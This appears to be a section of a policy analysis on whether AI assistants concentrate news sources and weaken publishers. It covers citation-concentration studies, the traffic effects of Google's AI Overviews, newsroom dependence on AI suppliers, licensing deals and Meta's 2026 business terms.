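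If somebody keeps a copy of a closed news outlet's archive, a new owner can put it back online in days. But reporting that was never done can't be recovered. If no journalist attended a meeting in 2026, a newspaper founded in 2036 can find the minutes but no report of what people argued about in the corridor.

Reading habits may be the slowest to return. Daily newspaper circulation in the United States has fallen from between 50 and 60 million at the turn of the century to just over 15 million, according to Fortune (2025). Many of those readers moved to other news sources, but a revived local paper would have to win back people who no longer expect to pay for one. The Beijing quizzes suggest that habits can change within months, at least among students who are paid to try.

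The table compares how long each kind of control or loss takes to reverse. For the three governments that fell, that time is measured from when they lost power.

| Lever or cause | Case | Time to reverse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing public television's managers | Poland, 2016–2023 | 2 months from the election, 6 days from the change of government |
| The same, secured by a new law | Hungary, 2010–2026 | Under 3 months to remove the managers, 7 to choose a new head |
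| Party ownership and instructions to editors | East Germany, 1949–1989 | Under 4 months to legal press freedom; regional monopolies remained |
| State-linked ownership, closures and prison | Russia, since 2001 | Not reversed after 25 years |
| Lost income | US local newspapers | 48 years at the current rate of start-ups, if closures stopped |
| Low demand for uncensored news | Beijing students, 2015–2017 | Partly reversed after 4 months of encouragement |

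Formal control was the easiest to reverse once the government had changed. Elections removed the governments in Poland and Hungary, and in East Germany the regime collapsed. This supports the objection that control of the news depends on political power more than it creates that power. Hungary is the clearest example, because Fidesz still had its media when it lost. But the governments that controlled the news most completely also lasted longest, and we cannot tell from these cases how much of that was due to the news and how much to the police.

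### Why these cases cannot give a base rate

Any estimate of how permanent media control would be depends on the yearly chance that it ends, but a rate calculated from these histories reflects the choice of cases more than how often control ends in the world. The four governments held control for about 8, 16, 40 and 25 years, a total of 89, and three of them lost it. Dividing 3 by 89 gives 3.4% a year. If Poland is replaced with North Korea, where the state has controlled the news since 1948, there are two endings in about 159 years, or 1.3% a year. Changing one case out of four cuts the rate by more than half.

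Adding more cases would help less than it seems. Most of the communist governments of eastern Europe lost control of their press between 1989 and 1991, largely because the Soviet Union decided to stop supporting them, so counting each country separately would count that decision several times.

All four systems of control also predate advanced AI. They relied on editors, censors and police officers, many of whom served the next government or stopped obeying the old one. Poland's new minister could dismiss TVP's managers because TVP was a Polish state-owned company. If most Poles had got their news from a foreign company's AI assistant, the minister could not have dismissed that company's managers.

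## Measurements of how concentrated AI news sources are

Few people depend on an AI assistant for news yet. The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026), which draws on a survey of about 97,500 people in 48 markets, found that 10% used chatbots such as ChatGPT or Gemini for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier. Only 1% called AI their main source. Use for news doubled to 14% in South Korea and to 12% in Greece, but did not grow in the United States, Britain, France or Germany. Britain had the lowest use of any market (4%) and the lowest trust in chatbots' answers (6%).

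In a Reuters Institute survey, 17% of the youngest age group use chatbots for news, compared with 5% of the oldest. Use is also higher among people who follow the news closely, at 18% of the most intensive news consumers compared with 7% of people who get news only once a day. For now, therefore, the people most exposed to a slanted assistant are also the most likely to notice the slant, because they read several outlets and look things up for themselves.

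Everyone else mostly gets news in other ways. Each week 54% of people use social media and video networks for news, 52% watch it on television and 51% visit news organisations' own sites and apps. The Reuters Institute overview reports that 12% now get news only from social media and video networks, twice the share in 2020. This is more worrying because these people have few habits that would lead them to a second account of events. If an assistant replaced their social media feed, they would depend on it much more than today's chatbot users do.

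Prat's index of media power gives a rough idea of what these numbers mean. Suppose the 1% whose main source is AI use nothing else, and the other 9% give it a fifth of their attention. The attention share of all assistants together is then

1% + 9% × 0.2 = 2.8%

If one company ran every assistant, its worst-case power would be 0.028/0.972, enough to overturn a lead of about three points. That would matter in a close election, but it is far from control. If half the public gave assistants half their attention, assistants' share of attention would be 25%, which in Prat's example was enough to overturn a 33-point lead.

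These figures leave out the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results, because the survey covered only standalone chatbots. Many more people may see the overviews, since they appear automatically. France was the last country to get them, on 22 July 2026, according to *Le jour d'après* (Deaure, 2026). However, Google turns them off for most searches about breaking news and shows links to original reports instead. A voter who searches for today's headlines about the minister would probably see newspapers' own stories, while one who asks how road contracts are awarded might get a summary.

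Among people who use chatbots for news, 42% say they always or often click through to the sources, compared with 44% of people who use search engines for news and 36% of those who use social media. Among all people, including the great majority who never ask a chatbot about the news, the figure is 4%. Carragher and Carley cite an estimate that readers click roughly one AI citation link in twenty. This measures something different from the survey, since someone who often opens one link may ignore the other nine, but the gap is large enough to suggest that people may overstate how often they click.

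### Which assistants people use

The surveys are a better measure of how many people each assistant reaches than of its market share. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* found that in 2025, 22% of respondents across six countries used ChatGPT each week for any purpose, more than any other AI tool. Since 34% used some generative AI tool, ChatGPT reached about two-thirds of those users (22 ÷ 34 = 65%). This is not the same as a 65% market share, because one person can use several assistants. The figures are also more than a year old, and this market changes quickly.

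Trust is concentrated too. In the same survey, 29% said they trusted ChatGPT, 18% trusted Gemini, and 12% each trusted Copilot and Meta AI. Most other brands scored below 10%, mainly because people had not heard of them. A new assistant with a better range of sources would therefore start at a disadvantage.

Early leads on the internet can last a long time. The media scholar Rasmus Kleis Nielsen calculated that the ten most popular online platforms account for about half of the time Americans spend online and are on average more than twenty years old. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a list of today's leaders leaves out early leaders that disappeared.

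### Comparing citations with traffic

Even if few people use assistants for news, it matters which outlets assistants send them to. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, by Carragher and Carley, is the broadest attempt to measure which outlets those are.

The researchers first had to find out who owns the world's news sites, because no international register exists. They took lists of broadcasting companies' holdings from Wikipedia, found each outlet's website, and removed shops, streaming services and other sites that were not news. This left 9,761 outlets with a known owner. They took estimates of visits to each one from the analytics company SimilarWeb, and calculated the HHI, the standard index of concentration, for the 77 countries where they could identify at least five owners.

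News was already fairly concentrated before AI. In the 42 countries with the best data, the median Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) was 1,715, equivalent to about six owners of equal size, and the four largest owners typically had 72% of the traffic. Grouping outlets by owner raised the index by a median of 30%, so counting websites alone overstates how many independent sources a country has.

Carragher and Carley got their citation data from Ahrefs, a company that records how often AI systems cite each website. Ahrefs asks five systems questions drawn from the related questions that Google shows its users. Carragher and Carley then calculated a second HHI from each outlet's share of citations and divided it by the HHI for traffic to the same outlets. A ratio above 1 means that the AI system's citations are more concentrated than the public's visits.

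| AI system | Ratio by outlet | Ratio by owner | Countries where citations were more concentrated, by outlet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini | 2.08 | 1.79 | 65 of 76 |
| Copilot | 1.60 | 1.33 | 59 of 76 |
| Google AI Overviews | 1.57 | 1.34 | 60 of 76 |
| ChatGPT | 1.35 | 1.33 | 61 of 76 |
| Grok | 1.23 | 1.11 | 51 of 76 |

The ratios are medians across countries. To illustrate their size, take a hypothetical country where five owners have 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10% of news traffic, which gives an HHI of 2,250. If they get 45, 25, 15, 10 and 5% of an assistant's citations, the HHI is 3,000 and the ratio is 1.33, the same as ChatGPT's by owner. The largest owner's share rises by half and the smallest owner's falls by half, but all five are still cited. Concentration goes from the level of a market with 4.4 equal-sized owners to one with 3.3.

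Popularity only partly explains which outlets AI systems cite. The outlet they cite most is also the most visited in only 21 of 76 countries. The systems also agree with each other more than popularity can explain. The typical correlation between a system's ranking of outlets and the ranking by traffic is 0.51. If two systems resembled each other only because both followed traffic, the correlation between their rankings would be about 0.51 × 0.51, or 0.26, but it is 0.65. The systems may use similar search indexes, or may have learned to treat similar kinds of sources as reliable, but the study does not identify the reason.

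That agreement makes asking a second assistant less useful than it seems. It still helps, since 0.65 is well short of perfect agreement. Carragher and Carley conclude that consulting several systems gives a reader noticeably more variety than relying on one.

The ratio of citation concentration to traffic concentration tended to be higher in countries where news ownership was more dispersed, though its correlation with ownership concentration was modest, at −0.32. In absolute terms, citations were still most concentrated in countries that already had a few dominant owners. The ratio was also higher in countries where people trust the news less, but the study could not explain why.

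### How far to trust the commercial data

The ownership labels are reasonably good for large outlets and patchy for small ones. In a comparison with an American newspaper directory, 73.5% of the labels matched, but those outlets received 91.9% of the traffic. Most errors came from recent sales that Wikipedia's editors had not recorded. Across all countries, outlets with a known owner account for 70% of news traffic but only 29% of news sites. Small independent sites are the most likely to be missing, so poorly covered countries can look more concentrated than they are.

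A bigger problem with the citation data is that Ahrefs's questions, which it does not publish, are mostly in English and weighted towards the United States. Outlets that publish in English get 40% of the traffic in the data but 62% of the citations. An English question about Brazil will tend to bring up the few Brazilian outlets with English pages, which could make Brazilian citations look narrow regardless of how Brazilians use AI.

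Carragher and Carley therefore repeated the test with Search Arena, a collection of questions that real users put to AI systems, about 40% of them in other languages. Citations were again more concentrated than traffic, by a factor of 1.60 to 1.76 at the outlet level. But these results cover only 13 to 31 countries and have wide margins of error. They also found in this collection that AI systems cite state-controlled outlets more than comparable commercial ones when people ask in the country's own language.

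Part of the concentration may come from the format. A person can visit dozens of news sites in a month, while an assistant cites a few sources per answer. If it always cites the two or three best-known outlets, those that many people read but rank fourth get almost no citations. Some narrowing is probably unavoidable in any system that gives short answers, whatever its developer intends, so it is less reason for suspicion, but it still affects the outlets left out.

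### AI Overviews and the Paramount merger

Carragher and Carley compare AI's possible effect on news concentration with that of an ordinary media merger. By their measure, Paramount's purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery, which twelve state attorneys general challenged, raised the concentration of American news traffic by 9.9%.

They then imagine that everyone who now reaches a news site through unpaid search results uses Google's AI Overviews instead, and that readers divide their attention among outlets in proportion to the overviews' citations. Concentration in the United States would rise by 33.3%, about 3.4 times as much as from the merger. In the median country it would rise by 26.3%, and it would increase in 49 of the 67 countries they could test.

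This is a scenario and not a forecast, and nearly all of its force comes from two assumptions. It supposes that AI Overviews handle every search, although Google does not show them for most breaking news. A smaller share would have a smaller effect. Because the HHI squares each share, moving part of the way towards a more concentrated pattern raises the index by less than a proportional amount. If overviews handled a quarter of search traffic, the rise in the United States could therefore be no more than

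33.3% × 0.25 = 8.3%

which is less than the effect of the merger. To match the merger, overviews would have to handle at least 30% of search traffic (9.9 ÷ 33.3).

The scenario also assumes that readers click on citations. If people read the overview without clicking any links, the cited outlets gain no visits, and we can learn little from a shift in citations about where attention goes. Carragher and Carley acknowledge that finding out whether traffic comes to follow citations would require data collected over time, and they describe their AI findings as hypotheses for others to test.

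Even if both assumptions held, a merger and a change in citations would affect the news differently. After the merger, one owner can replace the editors of both CBS News and CNN. AI Overviews might send more readers to a large newspaper group, but that group would gain no power over its rivals' newsrooms. Google would have the power to choose among outlets, but the index leaves Google out because it credits attention only to the outlets cited. The comparison therefore probably overstates how much AI increases the power of news owners, and it does not measure the power of the AI company.

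### A hundred British questions

A British study, *AI's got news for you*, looks more closely at individual outlets. In October and November 2025, Roa Powell and Carsten Jung of the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a think tank, put 100 news questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews, and collected more than 2,500 links. Another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the questions, which ranged from politics to celebrities and sport. Google produced an overview for only 61 of the questions.

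In *AI answers cite 'narrow range' of top newsbrands*, Tobitt (2026) reports that the top brand in each tool received, on average, 34% of the tool's links to news outlets. The BBC led with 41% in AI Overviews and 31% in Perplexity, and the *Guardian* led with 37% in Gemini and 27% in ChatGPT. The leading brand typically had about four times as many links as the next. The BBC alone adds 41², or 1,681 points, to the HHI for AI Overviews, nearly enough to reach the American threshold for a highly concentrated market.

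IPPR's *Revealed* (2026) reports that ChatGPT cited the *Guardian* in 58% of its answers, the *Telegraph* in 4%, the *Sun* in 1% and the *Daily Mail* in none. In the same study, neither ChatGPT nor Gemini cited the BBC, the UK's most popular news source.

ChatGPT and Gemini never cited the BBC, mostly because the BBC chose to block AI companies from collecting its articles. ChatGPT seems to respect the block. Google's other tool, AI Overviews, cited the BBC most. At the time of the test, publishers could keep their work out of Gemini without affecting their place in Google Search, but could not do the same for AI Overviews. Perplexity cited the BBC despite the block, and said it had obtained material through outside companies. So the outlets a reader sees can depend on technical settings and contracts that have little to do with the quality of the journalism.

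The *Guardian*'s licensing deal with OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, might explain some of its prominence. But the *Guardian* also came first in Google's Gemini. Its website is free to read, which may matter as much as the deal.

Nielsen's *Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated than other forms of access* calculates an HHI for each of the four tools from Powell and Jung's figures. It compares these with earlier calculations, by Nielsen and Richard Fletcher, of how concentrated online news use was in Britain in 2017. News use was then most concentrated among people who went directly to news sites, and less so among those who used search engines, aggregators or social media. All four AI tools were far more concentrated than any of these.

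Nielsen warns that the two sets of data are not directly comparable. Most of the 2017 data came from tracking what real people read, while the AI data came from 100 invented questions. Real users ask about their town, their football club or a headline they have just seen, and those questions might bring up a wider range of outlets. The data were also collected eight years apart, so some of the difference could be due to changes in British news rather than AI. A fairer test would track what the same people read through search and through an assistant in the same month.

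Researchers have found similar results outside Britain. Nielsen mentions a French study by Nikos Smyrnaios and Olivier Koch that used a somewhat different method and found an HHI of around 2,000, which Nielsen treats as the threshold for a highly concentrated market. Three teams with different questions, countries and methods have now found that AI tools draw on a narrow set of outlets. This makes the overall finding fairly secure, though the degree of concentration is still uncertain.

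### Where readers go when they click

Citation counts cannot show whether anyone reads the cited article. *LLMs as Gatekeepers* (Zhou, Proserpio and Goli, 2026) measures visits instead, using monthly estimates from the analytics company SEMrush of how many people each of five assistants sent to 8,082 news and information sites until December 2025.

In 2025 the HHI for visits from ordinary search was 57. For visits from assistants it ranged from 166 for Grok to 475 for Perplexity, roughly three to eight times as high. Grok was also the least concentrated system in Carragher and Carley's citation data. People who click on AI citations seem to end up at a narrower set of sites, which gives the merger scenario some support. However, the study did not cover AI Overviews or the many readers who never click.

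All of these figures are low. An HHI of 475 is equivalent to a market split equally among about 21 sites, and 166 to one split among about 60. The figures are much lower than the British ones mainly because Zhou and colleagues treated thousands of sites as one market, including charities, academic journals and outlets of every political leaning, while Nielsen looked at the leading news brands in one country. The ratios within each study are more informative than the absolute figures.

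Newspapers received 23.6% of the visits that came from search but only 6 to 13% of those from assistants. Charities and other institutions received 11% of visits from search and 22 to 34% from assistants, while academic journals received less than 2% from search and 10 to 16% from assistants. On average, the sites that assistants sent people to had better ratings for factual accuracy, so a narrow selection of sources can be reliable. But charities' websites rarely break stories like the one about a minister's road contract, so the change in the kind of source may matter more than the change in the HHI.

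Publishers that block AI assistants can make the concentration worse. By the end of 2025, 3,224 of the 8,082 sites had at some point told at least one assistant's software to stay away. Newspapers and sites with high accuracy ratings were much more likely to do so. A site that blocked Perplexity lost 46 to 48% of its visits from there. Zhou and colleagues found that when sites accounting for another 10% of the traffic in a size group blocked Perplexity, those in the group that stayed received about 52% more visits from it. Most of the gain went to the largest publishers rather than to small outlets.

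Blocking explains only part of the increase. Perplexity's monthly HHI rose from about 260 when it launched to about 590 at the end of 2025, while the range of sites it could reach hardly narrowed. The rest of the increase must come from how Perplexity chooses sources or from what its users ask and click.

### Owners with interests in both industries

None of these measures shows whether the owner of a news outlet also has a stake in AI. *Media Capture*, a 2026 report by the American campaign group MediaJustice, lists many of the connections between news owners and AI. The table combines its findings with the Paramount merger, which closed after the report came out, and Musk's ownership of Grok.

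| Owner or investor | Interest in AI | Interest in news |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elon Musk | Grok | The social network X |
| Larry Ellison and family | Oracle, which builds data centres for AI | Paramount, with CBS News and CNN; Oracle's 15% of TikTok's American business |
| Jeff Bezos | Amazon | *The Washington Post* |
| Marc Benioff | Salesforce | *Time* |
| Marc Andreessen | Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies | The newsletter platform Substack; early money for The Free Press |

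The Ellisons' holdings cover the most stages between a reporter and a reader. Larry Ellison, Oracle's founder, put up $6 billion towards the $8 billion takeover of Paramount in 2025, and his son David runs the company. Paramount then bought The Free Press, an opinion site that Andreessen had helped fund, and made its founder, Bari Weiss, editor-in-chief of CBS News. Oracle also holds the data of TikTok's 170 million American users and oversees the algorithm that selects their videos, although TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, still owns the underlying technology and licenses it to the American business.

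MediaJustice treats these connections as a single system of control, which is a stronger claim than its evidence supports. It reports that TikTok seemed to suppress criticism of President Trump within days of the ownership change in January 2026. But according to the headline of the NPR article it cites, researchers found no evidence of censorship, though they remained wary. Its evidence is stronger for editorial decisions at outlets that these people own. Bezos stopped *The Washington Post* from endorsing Kamala Harris for president, for example, and hundreds of thousands of subscribers then cancelled. Owners can overrule their editors, but they may lose subscribers when readers notice.

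Of the people in the table, only Musk controls one of the assistants in the citation studies. Ellison's company, Oracle, supplies computing power, which would not by itself let him decide what an assistant says about the minister. Amazon and Salesforce sell AI to businesses, and neither company's products appear in the citation data. The studies also contain no evidence that any assistant cites its owner's outlets more than others. A researcher could check this by comparing how often Grok and its rivals link to posts on X.

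Licensing deals connect many more outlets to AI companies than ownership does. News Corp signed one with OpenAI worth $250 million, and Axel Springer, the *Financial Times* and Condé Nast each have deals with at least two AI companies. Small outlets rarely have enough material to sell. If assistants come to cite licensed sources over others, these deals could concentrate citations among even fewer outlets.

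### Why narrow sources are not yet control

If only the *Daily Mail* had the minister's audit and other newspapers ignored the story, a ChatGPT user would be unlikely to hear about it, even though nobody had decided to hide it. In the British figures, ChatGPT cited the *Mail* in none of its answers. But if the *Guardian* had the audit, ChatGPT would probably mention it, and the government would gain little from silencing the *Mail*. Narrow citation makes some outlets very influential and others almost invisible, but it doesn't give anyone a veto over the news.

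A government would struggle to keep a story from every assistant's users, because the tools in the British test left out quite different news sources. A story that only the BBC carried would probably reach users of AI Overviews but not users of ChatGPT or Gemini. AI Overviews used the BBC for just over half of the questions that produced an overview. These differences may not last, since the systems' rankings already resemble each other more than they resemble public taste, and deals or blocks could make them more alike.

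The companies can also change their sources quickly. Tobitt reports Powell and Jung's observation that the outlets an assistant cites "can change overnight". A newspaper that depends on one assistant for readers could lose them without warning or explanation. A company could also widen its range of sources in a day if customers or regulators demanded it, so a narrow range is much easier to undo than the closure of a newspaper.

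If an AI assistant left out a story, most people would still hear it elsewhere. Nine in ten people do not use a chatbot for news in a given week, and those who do tend to use many other sources. Even in a country where most people relied on chatbots for news, a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of citations would be a poor measure of control, because it counts links rather than the facts reported. For example, an assistant could cite twenty newspapers about a road contract without naming the minister involved, or cite only one and report everything an audit of the contract found.

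## Evidence from newsrooms, contracts and web traffic

A newspaper can lose much of its independence without changing owner. Its readers may reach it through a search engine, its newsroom may depend on an AI company's software, and the same company may pay it a licence fee. The editor is still free to publish the audit about the transport minister, but may have fewer reporters to check it and may risk more by offending the company.

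### What AI Overviews do to clicks

The best evidence on lost readers comes from a randomised trial reported in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026). The trial recruited 1,065 Americans who used Chrome on a desktop computer and paid them to keep an extension installed for two weeks. The extension hid Google's AI Overviews for 374 of them, chosen at random, and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Another 396 saw Google as usual, and the remaining 295 got AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search, for every query. Over 95% of people in the first two groups noticed no change or were unsure whether there had been one.

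The extension recorded when Google would have shown an overview, so the researchers could compare the same kinds of search with and without one. In the revised results, Agarwal and Sen report that overviews cut clicks on unpaid links to other websites by 39.8% and raised the number of searches without any such click by 34.5%. The trade site PPC Land gives the averages behind these percentages:

| Searches that would trigger an overview | Overview shown | Overview hidden |
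| --- | --- | --- |
| Clicks on unpaid links per search | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Searches without such a click | 73% | 54% |

The two groups clicked about equally often on searches that would not have triggered an overview. This is strong evidence that the overviews caused the difference.

Google showed overviews for only about 41% of searches, so the loss across all searches was smaller. Overviews cost 0.25 clicks when they appeared, which averages out at 0.41 × 0.25, or about 0.10 clicks per search. People using ordinary Google made 0.53 clicks per search, and would therefore have made about 0.63 without overviews. The overall loss was

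0.10 ÷ 0.63 = 16%

Most of the damage was to searches for information, which made up 71% of the total. Searches for a particular website or a product showed no clear effect, although there were fewer of them. A voter who asks Google how the ministry awards road contracts may read only the overview, but one who types in a newspaper's name probably still reaches its site.

The people who lost their overviews were as satisfied with Google as everyone else and found information just as easily. They also clicked on advertisements about as often, so Google seems to lose few ad clicks by keeping readers on its own page, though the trial could have missed a small effect.

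Before the trial began, Google's head of search wrote in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* (Reid, 2025) that people were happier with AI in search and were searching more than ever. After the Pew Research Center found that people clicked about half as often when they saw a summary, Google said Pew had used "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", according to PPC Land. That objection applies less to a randomised trial of people's own searches. The trial also found no sign of higher-quality clicks, since people stayed on the websites they visited for about as long whether or not Google showed overviews. But the two-week trial was too short to tell whether overviews make people search more over several years, so Google could still be right about that.

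The trial also left out phones and covered every kind of website, not only news. Google does not show overviews for most breaking news, so newspapers may lose less than 16% of their clicks from search, mainly on explainers and older articles.

People clicked far more as soon as the extension removed Overviews, even though Overviews had been a standard part of American search for about 20 months when the trial began. This is the most encouraging result for anyone worried that the loss of traffic is permanent, because it shows that people had not lost the habit of visiting websites. Google could probably restore much of this traffic in a day, but publishers cannot make it do so.

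The group with AI Mode made 0.36 clicks per search, about a third fewer than people using ordinary Google. Many in this group uninstalled the extension or found ways around it, so the comparison is rough. Those who stayed rated their satisfaction more than a point lower on a five-point scale. Publishers would probably lose more readers if Google moved everyone to AI Mode, but many users would resist.

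### A second estimate from Wikipedia

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, used the staggered release of Google's AI overviews, which became standard in the United States in May 2024 but did not reach the European Union until early 2025. They compared search-engine visits to about half a million English Wikipedia articles with visits to the same articles in German, and then in French.

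The English and foreign-language figures moved together until May 2024. From then until December, visits to the English articles fell by 5.45% relative to the German ones and 4.82% relative to the French. The researchers estimated the loss at about 100 million visits a month.

This looks much smaller than the trial's 39.8%, but that figure covers only searches with an overview, while the Wikipedia figures average over everyone who arrived from a search engine. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. If American readers accounted for the whole loss, their visits fell by

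5.45% ÷ 0.40 = 14%

or 12% using the French comparison. That is close to the 16% from the trial. The match is partly luck, because Google showed overviews less consistently in 2024 and some English-speaking readers elsewhere also got them that year. Still, two very different methods suggest that overviews cost websites something like a seventh of their visits from search.

Industry estimates are often higher. The search analytics company Ahrefs put the loss for top-ranked pages at 34.5% in April 2025 and 58% in February 2026, according to PPC Land. Such estimates apply only to searches with an overview, and their methods cannot rule out that other changes in Google or its users contributed to the loss.

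Publishers have complained about Google for years, but they were not always right about its effect on their traffic. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite research on Google News, which lists headlines and links. Other publishers lost traffic when Google News dropped Associated Press articles, and Spanish publishers lost traffic when it closed in Spain. An AI overview may answer people's questions, which gives them less reason to click than a page of headlines does.

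### From lost clicks to lost reporters

Neither study measured what the lost visits cost publishers. The following example roughly estimates that cost for an imaginary regional newspaper. All its inputs are assumptions, though two are partly based on evidence. The share of visits from Google comes from a German manager who told the researcher Felix Simon that search brought in two-thirds of the publisher's online audience, 90% of it through Google. The share of those visits lost is the average from the trial.

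| Assumption | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Yearly income | $5 million |
| Income that rises and falls with visits | $3 million |
| Share of visits that come through Google | 60% |
| Share of those visits lost to overviews | 16% |
| Number of reporters | 25 |
| Yearly cost of a reporter | $80,000 |

The newspaper loses

$3 million × 0.60 × 0.16 = $288,000

a year, or the cost of 3.6 reporters. This is less than 6% of its income, but if the owner makes all the cuts in reporting, 14% of the reporters go.

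The result depends heavily on the share of visits lost. If the newspaper loses 5% of its visits, as Wikipedia did, it loses $90,000, or the cost of about one reporter. If Google showed overviews for every search and each had the same effect as in the trial, the loss would be about $720,000, or the cost of nine reporters.

The example may overstate the immediate damage, because someone who arrives from Google and leaves after one article probably earns the newspaper less than a regular reader. But some of those visitors would have become regular readers. Agarwal and Sen point out that visits help publishers win subscribers and learn what their audience wants, so a newspaper that loses visits this year may have fewer subscribers in five years.

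Losing three or four reporters is much less serious for a newspaper than closing, and the research on closures and corruption does not show what effect the smaller loss would have. The newspaper might only run fewer restaurant reviews, or it might decide it can no longer spare someone for two weeks to check an 80-page audit.

### The same companies in the newsroom

Google and other platforms have long influenced how many people see a story. Simon (2022) argues in *The Elephant in the Room* that AI extends their power to the production of news, because newsrooms now rely on the same companies for the tools they use to make it.

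Simon's later report, *Artificial Intelligence in the News* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2024), is based on interviews between July 2021 and September 2023 with 134 news workers at 35 organisations in the United States, Britain and Germany, and with 36 outside experts. It describes newsrooms using AI from Google, Amazon and Microsoft for almost everything. *The Washington Post* used an Amazon service to turn scanned documents into searchable text for investigations. Germany's *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* used Google's AI to predict which articles would do best behind its paywall. A manager at a large British news organisation told Simon that nobody could use AI without using these technology companies in some way.

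Most publishers in the sample bought from more than one of the three companies, which gave them some protection. They also used the companies mostly for business and distribution, so editors still made the main decisions about stories. Larger organisations were much more likely to build some of their own tools.

The sample included no local newspapers, and Simon began with people whose jobs involved AI, who may notice dependence more than their colleagues. Most of the interviews took place before ChatGPT's release or in the first weeks after it. In later interviews, which continued until 2024, Simon found no single dominant system. In a 2026 review of the research, Sorrentino and colleagues conclude that small newsrooms are the most exposed because they have less money for alternatives and less bargaining power. They also find that suppliers mostly drive the adoption of AI, and that journalists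 seldom help design the tools.

### Why it is hard to change supplier

A newsroom depends on its supplier if leaving would cost more than staying. Businesses call this vendor lock-in, and it is much weaker than the permanent lock-in that MacAskill and others worry about. A German IT manager told Simon that changing technology providers was not like moving a box from one place to another. Programmers have to rebuild every tool that relied on the old system, and staff have to learn the new one.

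Suppose switching suppliers costs a newspaper $100,000 and the new system would last four years. The present supplier can then charge up to $25,000 a year more than a rival before the newspaper would save money by switching. This limited pricing power grows as the newspaper builds more of its work on the same system, but AI that writes software could reduce it by making the tools cheaper to rebuild.

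Publishers could avoid the problem by building their own AI, but few can afford to. Training a large model takes enormous computing power, and technology companies pay engineers far more than a newspaper can. Publishers also have too little data. A data scientist at a German news organisation told Simon that anyone who tried to work alone would have too few resources to make progress.

Using a supplier's AI can also strengthen the supplier. When Simon wrote the report for Columbia Journalism Review, several of Amazon's AI services used customers' material to improve Amazon's own models unless the customer opted out. Simon warned that many newsrooms would not know this, and added that suppliers could gain access to sensitive data, which would make it harder for newsrooms to protect their sources. If a reporter uploads the leaked audit to an outside service, the civil servant's safety depends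 partly on that company's security and on how it responds to a government's demand for data.

Journalists also cannot see why a supplier's model gives the answers it does. One German data journalist worried about sending pictures to Google for analysis without knowing what biases the system had learned. A British journalist compared an AI tool for investigations to an unreliable calculator, and checked by hand when it missed things it should have found. Such checks catch missing facts that a reporter expects to find, but are less likely to catch a missing name the reporter has never heard of.

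News organisations sometimes discover that they depend on a supplier only when it withdraws. The Associated Press, the *Los Angeles Times* and others used interactive graphics from Graphiq until Amazon bought the company in 2017 and ended the service for newsrooms. Amazon had no obvious political motive, and the newsrooms survived, but they had no say in the decision. A supplier of the system that runs a whole newsroom could do much more damage by withdrawing it.

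None of this is evidence that AI companies interfere with stories. Simon wrote in 2022 that it was unclear whether or how platforms would use this control.

### Who gets paid for licensing

Licence fees can replace some of the income lost to AI, but so far they have gone mostly to large publishers. Axel Springer and the Associated Press agreed to supply OpenAI with new articles as well as their archives, according to Columbia Journalism Review.

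Small publishers have less power to negotiate. If one regional newspaper withholds its articles, Google can usually write an overview from other sources, and the newspaper still loses visits. Agarwal and Sen therefore doubt that letting publishers opt out would bring back much traffic. They warn that licensing could concentrate money and visibility among publishers that are already powerful. Paying publishers each time an overview cites them would not fully solve the problem either, because it would not replace the relationships with readers that publishers build through visits. In Agarwal and Sen's data, links inside overviews produced only about 8% of all clicks.

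Publishers would have more power if they acted together. AI answers could get noticeably worse if most good publishers withheld their work, but each would be tempted to sell anyway.

A licence can also make an outlet less independent. Suppose an AI company pays the newspaper in the example $288,000 a year, exactly what it lost, so the newspaper can keep all 25 reporters. That money used to come from thousands of readers and many advertisers, none of whom could do much harm by leaving. Now one company can put the equivalent of 3.6 reporters' jobs at risk by not renewing the contract. The editor may hesitate over a critical story about the company even if the company has never complained about coverage.

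It is unclear whether a licence makes an outlet more visible in AI answers. Reddit became one of the most cited sources in AI Overviews after agreeing to share data with Google, and Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a study in which comments on Reddit increased after its users gained access to overviews. But the deal may not be the reason, since Reddit has answers to many questions that newspapers never cover. A better test would compare how often an assistant cited an outlet before and after the outlet signed a licence.

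Any gain in traffic may also be temporary. Montoya (2026) writes in *News orgs steer AI development away from Big Tech's capture* that the visits publishers gained from such deals have already declined. The article is an opinion piece, and Montoya works for the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against corporate monopolies.

### Meta's terms of October 2026

A platform can also change the standard terms that publishers must accept to keep using it. Meta tried this in October 2026 with new terms for business accounts on services including Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The terms would have let Meta's software collect and analyse the contents of any website associated with a business account without paying for the material, according to ABC News' *Meta delays new business terms after outcry over potential web scraping* (2026).

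Meta's advertisers had already given it similar rights to crawl their websites. The new terms would have extended these rights to other business users and allowed Meta to train its products on what it collected (Southern, 2026, *Meta's New Terms Expand Crawling Rights Beyond Advertisers*). A newspaper that used Facebook to reach readers would have had to let Meta collect and train on its articles or give up its account.

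Meta said it only wanted accurate information about products for sale and was not trying to collect news. But Nieman Lab, which first reported the terms on 15 October, consulted legal experts who thought the wording would allow Meta to do so. Meta removed the word "train" the next day. It then postponed the terms from 30 October to 20 November, and on 5 November it suspended them indefinitely (Tameez, 2026, *Meta pulls down controversial terms of service*). By then courts in Norway and Brazil had temporarily blocked the terms, Britain's competition authority had opened an investigation, and senators from both American parties had objected.

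Publishers won this round in three weeks, largely because so many of them acted at once. One newspaper closing its Facebook page would have achieved very little. In Norway, 180 media companies went to court together, supported by an association whose members account for about 97% of newspaper circulation.

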